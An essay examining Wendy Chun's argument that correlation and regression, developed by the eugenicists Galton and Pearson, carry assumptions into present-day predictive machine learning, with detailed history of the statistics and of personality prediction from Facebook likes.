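# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on correlation, eugenics and the statistical roots of machine learning

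## Chun's book and its argument about correlation

Correlation is a statistical measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who did most to develop it in late nineteenth-century Britain, were also leading advocates of eugenics, the programme of changing a human population by influencing who has children. In *Discriminating Data* (2021), the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun argues that this shared origin still matters because companies and public agencies that use past records to predict what people will do keep some of the eugenicists' assumptions, above all that the future ought to resemble a chosen part of the past. Her claim is partly historical and partly technical, and either part could be right even if the other is wrong.

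Chun studied both systems design engineering and English literature. She holds the Canada 150 Research Chair in New Media at Simon Fraser University and directs its Digital Democracies Institute, according to the profile *Wendy Chun*, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The book reflects both fields, alternating essays in cultural theory with handwritten statistics lessons by the mathematician Alex Barnett. The first of its four chapters, "Correlating Eugenics", presents the argument about correlation, and the others cover social networks, authenticity and recognition. In *Book Review*, a 2021 piece for the LSE Review of Books, the sociologist David Beer writes that the concept of correlation holds the whole study together.

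### Correlation, regression and prediction

Statisticians usually express a correlation as a coefficient, r, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relation. At 1 the points on a chart lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 there is little or no straight-line relation. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), the theoretical computer scientists Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo describe a survey of 56,000 students by University of Illinois researchers, which found that the more students drank, the lower their grades were. This could be because drinking harms grades, because struggling students drink to cope, or because students with hangovers skip class. Someone who only wants to predict grades doesn't need to know which explanation is right, as long as the pattern lasts.

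Linear regression makes such predictions with a straight-line formula. For the students, the formula might be predicted grade = a + b × drinks per week, with b negative. Analysts usually choose a and b by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With more inputs, such as earlier marks or hours of study, each input gets its own weight.

Predictive machine learning extends the procedure. An analyst fits a model to past records to predict or score new cases, which in Chun's examples are mainly people, such as job applicants, defendants and users of a social network. Some models are straight-line formulas. Neural networks are far more flexible, but developers still train them by reducing errors on existing examples. To see whether a model has learned anything general, the analyst runs a held-out test on past records that were not used in training.

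Eugenics had a larger aim than scoring applicants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that Galton coined the word for efforts to create a population of "superior" men and women through selective breeding. Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* quotes Pearson's phrase for it, "the directed and self-conscious evolution of the human race".

### The steps of the argument

Chun moves between history, theory and politics and does not set the argument out as a proof. Put in order, it runs as follows.

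1. British eugenicists developed correlation and linear regression, at least a century before the arrival of big data.
2. They used these methods to make the future repeat a selected past. They treated whatever people learned within a lifetime as "noise" and inherited difference as what counted, and they hoped to breed the next generation accordingly.
3. Data analysts use the same methods and verify their models against past data, so a model passes when it correctly predicts records from the same selected past.
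4. Predictions of this kind therefore tend to close off other futures, because people act on them and sort others by their likeness to earlier cases.

The book's introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, includes the example of a hiring program that Amazon trained on its own past hirings. The program favoured men over women with comparable résumés. If recruiters preferred men, a model that repeats this preference will do well when tested on held-out records, while a fairer model will do worse because its predictions differ from the recruiters' decisions. Chun concludes that where the captured past is racist and sexist, a model can count as correct only by making racist and sexist predictions. That is too strong for records in which prejudice had little influence on the outcome, but it fits the hiring case well. She summarises the point as "ground truth = deep fake",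 where "ground truth" means the records that developers treat as correct.

On page 52 Chun writes that correlation's eugenic history matters "not because it predisposes all uses of correlation towards eugenics", but because correlation, when it works, does so by "making the present and future coincide with a highly curated past". On this reading, her argument depends mostly on how people choose data and test models now. The origin of a method does not by itself settle its present use. A hiring program fitted to biased decisions, for example, would repeat the bias no matter who had invented regression. The eugenicists are a precedent because they used these tools to fix a social order in place and called it natural. But on page 59 Chun writes that correlation "contains within it the seeds of manipulation, segregation and misrepresentation", which puts the danger in the method itself. The two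 passages are hard to reconcile, and the milder one is much easier to defend.

Chun places prejudice in the "procedure, prediction, and logic" of algorithms as well as in their data (introduction, p. 16), so she does not think cleaner data would be enough. She has since made a related point about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the abstract of her July 2026 lecture at Leuphana University, *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory*, she objects to the presumption that ethics is something people add to AI afterwards to improve it.

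### What carried over and what changed

Chun finds several of the eugenicists' habits in present practice. Eugenicists collected data on whole populations, especially the poor, to chart how traits such as criminality passed from parents to children. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whom Chun cites, credits them with "the first database of the poor" and sees the software that now administers public services as its successor. Eugenicists also treated society as a laboratory, although they denied that they were experimenting on human beings, whereas today's data scientists, Chun writes, "openly embrace experimentation". Finally, eugenicists took correlation to be predictive in itself and used patterns in one generation's records to make predictions about the next.

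Similarities between eugenics and machine learning are weaker evidence of a connection than inherited methods are. Officials monitored the poor in poorhouses and elsewhere before Galton coined the word "eugenics", so surveillance alone does not make a practice eugenic. Confidence that a correlation will hold in the future is a closer link, since it is inherited along with the method.

Chun gives the differences as much room as the likenesses. The largest concerns homophily, the principle that similar people form ties with one another.

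| | Eugenics, early twentieth century | Data analytics, early twenty-first century |
|---|---|---|
| Group that matters | The nation, whose members share one fate | The network "neighbourhood", a cluster of similar users |
| Goal | National uplift | Escape |
| Homophily | An aspiration: like should have children with like | An axiom: like already forms ties with like |
| Focus | The population | The individual |
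| Use of a forecast | Prediction | Pre-emption, or acting before the event |

Chicago's "heat list", which the city's police have since discontinued, shows how the neighbourhood and the axiom work together. Chun writes in the introduction that the police wanted to identify the 420 people in the city most likely to kill or be killed, and judged them partly by their acquaintances. An arrest alongside someone who later became a gun victim counted as a "first-degree tie", however long ago it happened. Officers visited one man, whose only conviction was for a misdemeanour, because a childhood friend once arrested with him for marijuana had died in a shooting. The police did not need to enter anyone's race because, Chun argues, a person's acquaintances already reflect it in a city as segregated as Chicago.

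Chun has less evidence for the move from uplift to escape. Eugenicists believed that the "unfit" endangered everyone in the nation, so they wanted to control who had children. Chun contrasts them with James Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, who predicted in *The Sovereign Individual* in the 1990s that cyberspace would let a small elite "exit" egalitarian economics. She returned to the theme in her 2025 Berlin keynote, *Technofascism*. According to the abstract in visitBerlin's *Wendy Chun (Keynote)*, the talk focuses on escaping "a dying planet" rather than building mass movements. All this is evidence of what some investors and their favourite writers hope for, but not much evidence of what people who fit regression models are trying to do.

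Chun reads fears of an AI apocalypse as the other side of the same dream. On pages 12 to 16 of the introduction, she traces them to the habit of imagining machines as slaves, whose masters come to depend on them and therefore dread their revolt. She adds that in such an unequal society, people find it easier to picture human extinction than a world without injustice or capitalism. Her account addresses why the fear appeals to people and leaves open whether advanced AI is dangerous.

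### "Correlation is enough"

Chun criticises a claim from journalism. In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, argued that huge datasets were making the routine of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. He pointed out that Google ranked web pages by their incoming links without asking why one page was better than another, and matched advertisements to content without any theory of advertising. He thought science could do the same, writing that "Correlation is enough" and "Correlation supersedes causation". He also described companies like Google as treating their data as "a laboratory of the human condition", which is close to the attitude Chun attributes to the eugenicists. *Big Bro*, a review by the media scholar Alexander R. Galloway, places Anderson's hypothesis at the centre of Chun's book.

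People who worked on such methods thought the essay misdescribed their work. That same month the machine-learning researcher Fernando Pereira, in *The End of Theory* (2008) on the blog Earning My Turns, called Anderson's essay "deeply confused", arguing that the algorithms rest on statistical models and that without the constraints in those models the patterns would be mere coincidences. Anderson had also quoted Google's research director, Peter Norvig, as saying that one could increasingly succeed without models, but Calude and Longo report that Norvig denied saying it. The slogan is therefore less useful for understanding what statisticians believe than for understanding how firms behave when they act on a correlation without caring about its cause, and Chun's argument depends only on that behaviour.

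Chun wants to move beyond both celebrating and dismissing big data. She points out that causes often matter in practice, since developing a vaccine depends on knowing how a virus is built and behaves. She writes that Calude and Longo showed that analyses of big data must contain many spurious correlations simply because the datasets are so large.

Calude and Longo's proof draws on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large collection. Any string of nine 0s and 1s, even a random one, contains three equal digits at equal distances. In 011001100, for example, the first, fifth and ninth digits are all 0. Longer strings must contain longer regular series, and a related theorem covers relations among any fixed number of items in a database. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data. They show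 that most long strings are random, in the technical sense that no program can produce them from a shorter description. Their "correlation" is any such regularity, which is much broader than the correlation coefficient r, and their count covers all possible strings, whereas records about people have real structure. The result is a good reason not to trust a pattern merely because it appears in a large dataset. It does not show that any particular correlation is false, and Calude and Longo state that they do not oppose data science as such.

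The result also fits poorly with the rest of Chun's case. Spurious correlations tend to fail on new data, so a held-out test catches many of them. Chun worries most about correlations that hold up on new data. If prejudice shaped the training records, it shaped the held-out records too, and the test cannot separate a lasting fact about people from a pattern that discrimination produced. More careful testing helps rule out coincidences, but when the records reflect past discrimination, the analyst has to decide which ones are fit to learn from, and error scores cannot settle that decision.

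### What Chun wants to do with the tools

Chun states the book's aim on page 25 of the introduction: "Rather than condemn these tools as inherently eugenicist", she seeks to understand their limitations and possibilities by engaging their logic. She takes climate science as her example. A forecast of two degrees of warming describes the most probable result of past and present conduct, and people who trust the forecast try to change the conduct rather than correct the model. Chun proposes to read discriminatory predictions in the same way, so that the preference for men in Amazon's hiring program becomes evidence of how the company used to hire. A model can serve as evidence of past discrimination only if it reproduces the past faithfully, which is a quality Chun distrusts elsewhere.

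## How Galton and Pearson developed regression and correlation

Galton arrived at regression by studying sweet peas. He already believed that talent ran in families, and he wanted to know how strongly children inherit their parents' unusual traits, because any plan to breed better people depends on the answer. Sweet peas suited him because they fertilise themselves, so each plant has a single parent. In his 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, he admitted that he cared for the seeds only "as means of throwing light on heredity in man".

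### Sweet peas and family heights

Galton sorted seeds into seven sizes and sent packets to friends across Britain, from Nairn in Scotland to Cornwall, who planted a bed of each size and sent back the harvest. Seeds 0.21 inches across produced seeds averaging 0.175 inches, and seeds 0.15 inches across produced seeds averaging 0.153 inches. The larger seeds still had larger offspring, but the difference shrank from 0.06 inches between the parents to 0.022 inches between their offspring. Galton put the ratio of offspring difference to parent difference at one third, close to the 0.34 slope of a least-squares line through his seven averages.

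To get similar evidence about people, he offered prizes for family records, which gave him the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. When the mid-parent height was 3 inches above that, the children were about 2 inches above it on average. The children of short couples were also closer to the average than their parents, in the same proportion. This is regression toward the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measurement to be less extreme on a second, imperfectly correlated one.

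Galton explained regression toward the average by ancestry. He argued that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more distant ancestors, who are so numerous that on average they are ordinary. He compared the effect to pouring water into wine, which weakens strong and light wines by the same fraction. He also designed a forecasting machine with pulleys and weights. The operator set one weight to the mother's height and another to the father's, and a third moved to the most probable height of a son or daughter.

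Clayton (2024), in *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*, calls regression an obstacle to Galton's eugenic aims. Galton wrote that the law "tells heavily against the full hereditary transmission of any gift". If talent behaved like height, couples 3 units above the average would have children only 2 units above it. Selection would still raise the next generation's average, and Galton insisted that gifted couples were much likelier than mediocre ones to have gifted children. But he thought later generations would keep regressing toward the ancestral average. He observed that after about twenty generations, the descendants of specially bred "pedigree-wheat" showed no sign of their ancestors' size. He left open whether a selected line could ever settle at a new average.

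### Co-relation and Pearson's formula

In 1888 Galton turned from comparing generations to comparing different measurements of the same person. A very tall man usually has long forearms too, but they exceed the average by less than his height does. Chun, following the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, notes that Galton was also interested in identifying criminals. Police who identify people by their measurements learn less from the length of a person's forearm if they already know the person's height.

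Heights vary more than forearm lengths, so Galton divided each measurement by the typical spread of its kind. On this common scale, the slope is the same whether forearm length is predicted from height or height from forearm length. He called the relation a "co-relation" and used this slope, r, to measure its closeness. For height and forearm length, he found an r of 0.8.

Pearson, a professor of applied mathematics at University College London, supplied the standard formula in 1896:

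r = cov(x, y) / (s_x s_y)

To find the covariance, cov(x, y), one takes each case's distance above or below the average on x, multiplies it by the same case's distance on y, and averages the products. The standard deviations s_x and s_y measure how widely each quantity spreads. The line that predicts y from x then has

slope = r s_y / s_x

and the line that predicts x from y has slope r s_x / s_y.

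At this stage Pearson wanted a mathematics of heredity and evolution. He gave the 1896 paper the subtitle "Regression, Heredity and Panmixia" and tried the formula on Galton's family data. According to *Galton's Bend* (Wachsmuth, Wilkinson and Dallal, 2003), he found correlations in height ranging from 0.40 between fathers and sons to 0.28 between mothers and daughters, and concluded that children take after their fathers more than their mothers. Later he and Alice Lee collected their own family data and got about 0.5 for every pairing. Pearson then blamed the earlier difference on amateurs measuring Victorian mothers in high heels and piled-up hair.

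In Galton's height study, the slope from mid-parents to children was 2/3. When he read the same table in the other direction, he found that children 3 inches above the mean had mid-parents who averaged only 1 inch above it, a slope of 1/3. Multiplying the two slopes cancels the standard deviations and leaves r², so r² = 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and r is about 0.47.

The slopes differ because averaging two parents evens out some of their differences. Galton counted 32 couples who paired tall with short and 27 who were both tall or both short, and concluded that people married almost without regard to height. If so, mid-parents should vary less than individuals by a factor of √2, about 1.41, which makes one slope twice the other. His measurements were close to this, with half the population within 1.7 inches of the average and half the mid-parents within 1.22 inches, a ratio of 1.39. Starting from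 the slope of 2/3, these spreads imply a reverse slope of 2/3 × (1.22/1.7)², or 0.34. The Cambridge mathematician J. Hamilton Dickson got the same result when Galton sent him the problem with all mention of heredity removed.

### Regression without a cause

The analogy of diluting wine with water cannot explain why regression also runs from children to parents. Tall children have parents who are, on average, less tall than they are, yet children do not influence their parents' height. On Galton's common scale, the best prediction of one quantity is r times the other, so whenever r is less than 1 the prediction is less extreme than the value it starts from. No force is needed to pull heights toward the average. Remote ancestors may still influence a child's height, but regression is not evidence that they do.

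Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls this "a point not about genetics but about statistics". He simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions. The population as a whole did not change, but the 285 people with high first readings averaged more than 2 mmHg lower the second time, because chance had raised some of their first readings. The peas may have regressed for a similar reason. In *Correlation and Application of Statistics to Problems of Heredity*, part of his biography of Galton, Pearson acknowledged that the weight of one seed might not represent the true character of the mother plant.

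*On Galton's Change From "Reversion" to "Regression"* (Gorroochurn, 2016) says that Galton replaced the word "reversion" with "regression" because his height study showed him that the phenomenon was symmetric and not genetic. Clayton likewise says Galton gave up the ancestral theory once he saw the symmetry. Galton's own writings suggest that he changed his mind more slowly. He included both slopes and the wine comparison in the same 1886 paper, and he still cited the influence of ancestors in later writings on eugenics.

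In a 1934 reminiscence quoted by Clayton, Pearson described correlation as "a category broader than causation", with causation only its limit. When r is 1 or −1, one quantity determines the other exactly, and Pearson thought causation could mean nothing more than this kind of perfectly regular sequence. He regarded anything less regular as correlation of some degree. Stern (2018), in *Karl Pearson and the Logic of Science*, traces the underlying view to a philosophical novel that Pearson published in 1880, well before he worked on statistics.

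This scheme leaves out causes, which a breeder most needs to know. The readings of two thermometers in one room can have a correlation of nearly 1 although neither affects the other. Likewise, a correlation of 0.47 between parents and children could come from inheritance, from eating the same food, or from both, and choosing the parents would have a different effect in each case. Clayton points out that eugenics was a proposal to intervene, and that Pearson kept supporting it with causal explanations that his own philosophy did not allow, such as a hereditary "taint" behind crime and disease.

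### Did eugenicists develop the methods?

On page 59 Chun writes that "British eugenicists developed correlation and linear regression". The main steps were these:

| Step | Who and when | Problem at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Adrien-Marie Legendre, 1805; Carl Friedrich Gauss, 1809 | Orbits of comets and planets |
| Mathematics of errors that vary together | Auguste Bravais, 1846 | Fixing the position of a point |
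| Regression toward the mean, with a measured slope | Galton, 1877 to 1886 | Inheritance of size |
| A common scale for r | Galton, 1888 | Proportions of the body |
| Product-moment formula for r | Pearson, 1896 | Heredity and evolution |
| Regression line as the least-squares line, whatever the shape of the distribution | George Udny Yule, 1897 | Social statistics, including poor relief |

The claim holds up well for correlation. Bravais had related formulas, and Pearson credited him in 1896, but Galton and Pearson made r a general measure of association. The claim needs more qualification for linear regression. Dragović and Gajić (2022) point out in *Orthogonal and Linear Regressions and Pencils of Confocal Quadrics* that the method of least squares, which fits the line to data, goes back to Gauss and Legendre. Yule, who had worked under Pearson, combined least squares with Galton's regression.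 Chun also attributes the methods to "early twentieth-century biometric eugenicists", but every step in the table dates from the nineteenth century.

Galton put the older mathematics to a new use. Astronomers wanted to remove the errors that hid a true value, but for Galton the differences between individuals "were the very things I wanted to preserve", a remark the geneticist A.W.F. Edwards quotes in *Hereditary Genius*. A program that scores job applicants is closer to Galton's work than to the astronomers' in this respect, because it uses one way in which people differ to predict another.

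Chun separates Galton's "linear reversion" from modern linear regression. She writes that his goal was to maximise "good" deviation, whereas the goal of regression is to minimise deviation. She is right that the word has changed its meaning. Galton used "regression" for something he had observed, and Senn notes that statisticians now mostly use it for fitting linear relationships. But her contrast mixes up two kinds of deviation. Galton wanted more people far above the population average. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the data points and a line, which doesn't change how much people differ from one another. A eugenicist can therefore use least squares in pursuing Galton's goal.

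Chun also loosely describes the "best" line as the one that minimises "the distance" between the points and the line. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors in the quantity it predicts, and these errors are vertical distances on a chart. Pearson later studied a line that minimises squared perpendicular distances, which Dragović and Gajić explain suits cases where both measurements contain errors. In Galton's height data, this second line is the long axis of the ellipses he drew through his table, and it rises 2 inches in child's height for each inch of mid-parent height. The regression line rises only 2/3 of an inch. A forecast based on the long axis would therefore predict that tall couples have children much taller than themselves.

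### How far eugenics shaped the statistics

Galton and Pearson were eugenicists, and historians disagree about whether their eugenics affected the mathematics. Cowan argued in 1972 that Galton's statistical ideas grew out of his eugenics, because he needed a measure of hereditary resemblance and had to invent one. Galton's remark about the peas and his long search for family records support her argument.

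The sociologist Donald MacKenzie went further in *Statistics in Britain* (1981), writing that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". His best case is the tetrachoric correlation, which Pearson devised for traits recorded in only two categories, such as vaccinated and unvaccinated. The user assumes that a continuous, bell-shaped quantity underlies each pair of categories and estimates the r that direct measurement would have given. MacKenzie argues that Pearson's school needed this measure for its eugenic work because it let them compare the inheritance of traits such as tuberculosis and height. Yule objected that people who have died of smallpox are all equally dead, and preferred a measure that didn't assume an underlying continuous quantity. The episode is good evidence that a researcher's purpose can influence the choice of a statistic, but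 it concerns a later measure, not r itself.

Edwards, reviewing MacKenzie's book, found its social theory unnecessary. He wrote that Galton's ideas naturally reflected his life and interests, and called MacKenzie's conclusion about Galton "banal". This is a fair criticism of the general theory, but it does not address the particular case of the tetrachoric correlation.

Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, also disputes the link between Pearson's statistics and eugenics, drawing on the two laboratories he ran in London. Pearson reluctantly took over Galton's eugenics office in 1907, after telling Galton that his own biometric methods were probably not what eugenics needed. Its staff mainly collected family pedigrees, more than five hundred in the first two years, and compared death rates as insurance actuaries do, with correlation as a supplement. The laboratories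 had separate funds and journals, and Pearson's plan for their shared building put them at opposite ends of a floor. Magnello gives more credit for Pearson's statistics to the zoologist W.F.R. Weldon, whom Pearson met in 1892.

Magnello's account of the laboratories is detailed, but it mostly covers the years after 1906, so it does not establish why Pearson worked on correlation in the 1890s. He also separated biometry from eugenics less clearly in his publications. In 1904 he ended a study of siblings in *Biometrika*, the biometricians' journal, by urging the country "to alter the relative fertility of the good and the bad stocks". Magnello counts 49 papers on eugenics and says they make up 0.09% of his output, which would mean that he published more than 54,000 works. Presumably she meant 9%, and even that figure excludes papers like the one on siblings.

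The dates offer some support for her view. The historian Joe Cain, in *Eugenics, Karl Pearson and the Legacy of Anglo-Saxon Nativism*, writes that eugenics "comes together for Pearson around 1905", nine years after the formula. But in a 1912 lecture, partly reproduced in the slides *Statistics and eugenics*, Pearson recalled that showing how Darwinism applied to human problems "gave for many years the raison d'etre of my statistical work". He was looking back, before a eugenic audience, and applying Darwinism to people is a broader project than eugenics. Still, the remark makes it hard to believe that his statistics and eugenics had little to do with each other.

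Cowan's claim about motive therefore holds for Galton, and a weaker version of it holds for Pearson. The claim does not extend to the formula, since Bravais reached related mathematics by studying errors of position, and Dickson confirmed Galton's results without any reference to heredity. Clayton also goes too far in suggesting that correlation is easy to mistake for causation because its makers intended it to be. Galton began by looking for causes and only gradually stopped relying on them, and Pearson had rejected them before he took up statistics.

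Their ideas about heredity affected how they handled data. Wachsmuth and colleagues found that Galton's height data bend near the middle instead of following a straight line, probably because he pooled mothers and fathers, whose heights relate differently to their children's. Neither Galton nor Pearson noticed the bend. Wachsmuth and colleagues attribute this to the two men's determination to calculate general coefficients of heredity, which required one line for everybody. But a biologist with no interest in eugenics could have made the same mistake.

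## Heritable traits, from sibling studies to Facebook likes

Once Pearson could measure family resemblance in height, he turned to ability and character, which mattered more to eugenicists. *Heritage of Intellect*, a newspaper report of his 1903 lecture on the research, describes his data, some 6,000 forms on which teachers recorded the physical, mental and moral characteristics of brothers and sisters they taught. Siblings' mental ratings correlated at about 0.5, roughly the same as for height or eye colour. If a boy was ten points above average in ability, one would therefore expect his brother to be about five points above average.

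Pearson published the study in *Biometrika* in 1904. In a passage quoted by Clayton, he wrote that "we are forced, I think literally forced" to conclude that people inherit mental and physical traits in the same way and with the same intensity. He reasoned that a good home cannot change a child's eye colour, so siblings' resemblance in that trait must come from heredity. If homes did affect ability, he argued, siblings would be more alike in ability than in eye colour, and they were not. He also concluded, in a line Galton quoted in *The Foundation of Eugenics*, that no "scheme of wider or more thorough education" would make up for hereditary weakness.

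### Several explanations for one correlation

The simplest modern model of family resemblance shows what is wrong with the inference:

sibling correlation = ½ × heritability + shared environment

Heritability is the proportion of a trait's variation in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Shared environment is the proportion associated with conditions siblings have in common, such as their home. The ½ is there because siblings share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. The model assumes that genetic effects add up, that people pair up regardless of the trait, and that genes and homes vary independently.

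| Heritability | Shared environment | Siblings raised together | Identical twins raised together | Unrelated children raised together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pearson's correlation of 0.5 fits every row. Data on twins or adopted children could have shown which row applied to each trait, but he had data only on ordinary siblings. Eye colour presumably belongs in the first row, while ability could belong in the second and still have the same correlation.

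Even a heritability of 1 would not have supported his view of education. Heritability describes why people differ under present conditions. If every child in a town attended an equally bad school, schooling would explain none of the differences between them, yet a better school might help them all.

### Nature against nurture

In 1910 Pearson tried to measure the environment as well. *Nature and Nurture* (Pearson, 1910) explained correlation to a lay audience with a pack of cards and a bag of coloured balls. Someone draws a number of cards and counts the hearts, then draws the same number of balls and counts the yellow ones. Some of the ball draws copy the card draws, and the rest are independent. If half are copies, the correlation between the two counts is 0.5. Correlation thus measures the share of causes that two quantities have in common. For a father and son, Pearson called these common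 causes "the germ-plasm of the paternal stock or the hereditary factors". But a father and son may also share a house, a diet and a neighbourhood, which would count as copied draws too.

Pearson then compared the two kinds of correlation. Magnello reports that siblings' correlations for physical traits ran from 0.43 to 0.65, while correlations between children's traits and conditions such as their father's wages or their mother's employment ran from 0.00 to 0.11. Pearson's own table has a wider range for the environment, from about −0.16 to 0.24, with an average of 0.03. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1910) Nature and Nurture, the Problem of the Future* reports that the resemblance between close relatives averaged 0.50 to 0.52 across all the traits he considered. Pearson thought it "quite safe to say" that environment's influence was less than a fifth of heredity's, and possibly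 less than a tenth.

Magnello, who generally defends Pearson's statistics against the charge that eugenics shaped them, thinks he relied too heavily on his results here. She suggests the low correlations could have come from how he constructed his variables, the range of his scales, outliers or an unrepresentative sample.

The comparison itself is also flawed, because a sibling correlation reflects everything siblings share, including things no one has thought to record, whereas each environmental correlation reflects a single condition. Thirty independent conditions, each with a correlation of 0.1 with a trait, would together account for 30 × 0.1² = 0.3 of its variation. That equals the entire share attributed to shared environment in the second row of the table above, yet Pearson would have considered each condition negligible. His average also let positive and negative values cancel out.

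He knew that causes were hard to separate in such data, but he was much less careful when the conclusion favoured heredity. Earlier in the lecture, he had warned against concluding that mothers' drinking killed their children merely because alcoholic mothers lost more of them. Those mothers were also more likely to go out to work, because their husbands earned low wages in unhealthy trades, and any of these circumstances might explain the deaths.

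### From siblings to immigrants

By 1925 Pearson was using the inheritance of intelligence as a premise. He and Margaret Moul published a study of some 600 children of Russian and Polish Jewish immigrants at the Jews' Free School in East London to ask whether Britain should restrict such immigration. Delzell and Poliak (2012) re-examined the study in *Karl Pearson and Eugenics*. Teachers had rated the children on a scale that Pearson said measured "innate mental power, not … acquired knowledge". Among boys with two literate parents, 57% were rated intelligent or better, compared with 48% of the other boys. For girls the figures were 36% and 30%. Delzell and Poliak found some evidence of a real difference for the boys (p = 0.03) but none for the girls (p = 0.21).

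Pearson and Moul concluded that "since intelligence is strongly inherited", the parents' illiteracy reflected a lack of schooling more than a lack of intelligence. This may well be true, but neither result could have counted against heredity under their reasoning. They would have taken much brighter children among literate parents as confirmation of inheritance, and when the difference proved small, they decided that literacy was a poor measure of intelligence.

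They also judged the immigrants "somewhat inferior physically and mentally" to the native population, using data on non-Jewish children that other researchers had collected at other times. Two years later, Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes compared Jewish and non-Jewish pupils of similar social class at the same schools, using standardised tests. The Jewish pupils did better in many categories, and Pearson's own rating scale gave the same result. Davies and Hughes concluded that teachers' ratings could not be compared across schools.

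This finding also weakens the 1904 study. Siblings often attend the same school, so if some schools rate children more generously than others, siblings' ratings will be similar even when the siblings themselves are not.

### Factor analysis and the five-factor model

Chun traces the profiling of Facebook users back to this tradition. She writes that the methods of Kosinski and Cambridge Analytica "stem from twentieth-century eugenics". She also calls the five-factor model of personality the "product of" discredited eugenicists, and names the psychologists Charles Spearman, Raymond Cattell and Hans Eysenck. The model, known by the acronym OCEAN, describes people by their openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

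In 1904 Spearman, a psychologist in London, introduced factor analysis, a method of explaining many correlated measurements by a few unobserved traits. He had noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general ability lay behind all their marks. Suppose this ability has correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with three tests, and the tests have nothing else in common. The correlations between the tests are then the products of each pair of numbers, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. An analyst observes only these three correlations and works backwards. Since 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, the first test's correlation with the ability is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. The calculation would be the same if the common factor were a good school rather than an inherited ability.

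Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, applied the method to ratings of personality in the 1940s. Eysenck used it to argue for a few broad dimensions, including extraversion and neuroticism, which are both still part of OCEAN. So Chun has good reason to include them in the model's history.

The model's other source is the study of trait words, which starts from the idea that people coin words for the differences that matter to them. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert took nearly 18,000 such words from an English dictionary. Cattell condensed part of their list into 35 rating scales and found about a dozen factors. In 1961 the US Air Force psychologists Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found only five factors in ratings based on Cattell's scales. Lewis Goldberg later found five similar factors in much longer lists of adjectives that Cattell had not selected. *Latent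 human traits in the language of social media* (2018), which Kosinski and his colleague David Stillwell wrote with Kulkarni, Kern and others, accordingly traces personality traits to theory, "dictionary analyses" and surveys in which people describe themselves.

The study of words also leads back to Galton, who searched Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that it contained at least a thousand words for character. But counting words is not a eugenic method, and the phrase "product of" overstates the contribution of Chun's three psychologists, one of whom, Eysenck, argued for three factors and against five.

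Chun's best evidence that the model involves heredity is Robert McCrae and Geert Hofstede's description of it as "unique in asserting that traits have only biological bases". McCrae did hold this view, as part of a theory that he and Paul Costa proposed to explain the five factors. But psychologists can use the five factors to describe people without accepting that theory, and the word "unique" implies that rival theories allow for other causes.

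### Predicting traits from Facebook likes

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed how much a computer could infer about people from their Facebook likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* cites their work as one way to measure personality without a questionnaire, although the researchers needed questionnaires to build their models.

1. They collected the likes of about 58,000 American volunteers, along with details from their profiles and, for many of them, the results of personality and other tests.
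2. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 55,000 possible likes, entering 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 if not.
3. They reduced the table to 100 components by singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the combinations of columns that best reproduce the whole. If the same people tend to like a band and its singer, one component can largely stand for both. Each person then had 100 numbers instead of 55,000.
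4. They used these numbers to predict each trait, with linear regression for quantities such as age and logistic regression for two-way distinctions such as Democrat or Republican. Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum, but converts it into a probability.

They tested the models on people they had left out of the fitting. Given one person from each of two groups, the model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time for African American and white users, 88% for gay and heterosexual men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Few of the clues were obvious. Chun mentions that many gay men of a certain age are fond of Britney Spears.

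For personality, the measure of accuracy is the correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports similar values from Azucar and colleagues' meta-analysis of studies on several kinds of social media data.

| Trait | Kosinski and colleagues, likes only | Azucar and colleagues, various data |
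|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% (0.4²) of the variation in a trait. If scores follow a bell curve, a prediction with that correlation places someone on the correct side of the average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

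Chun's claim about the origin of these methods is partly right. Regression comes from the history she describes, though least squares is older, and Spearman's factor analysis contributed to the personality questionnaires. But the step that compresses the likes is singular value decomposition, which Eugenio Beltrami and Camille Jordan worked out in the 1870s as pure algebra. It is a different method from Spearman's, and closer to the line that minimises perpendicular distances, which Pearson studied in 1901 and statisticians now call the first principal component.

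### What Cambridge Analytica could do

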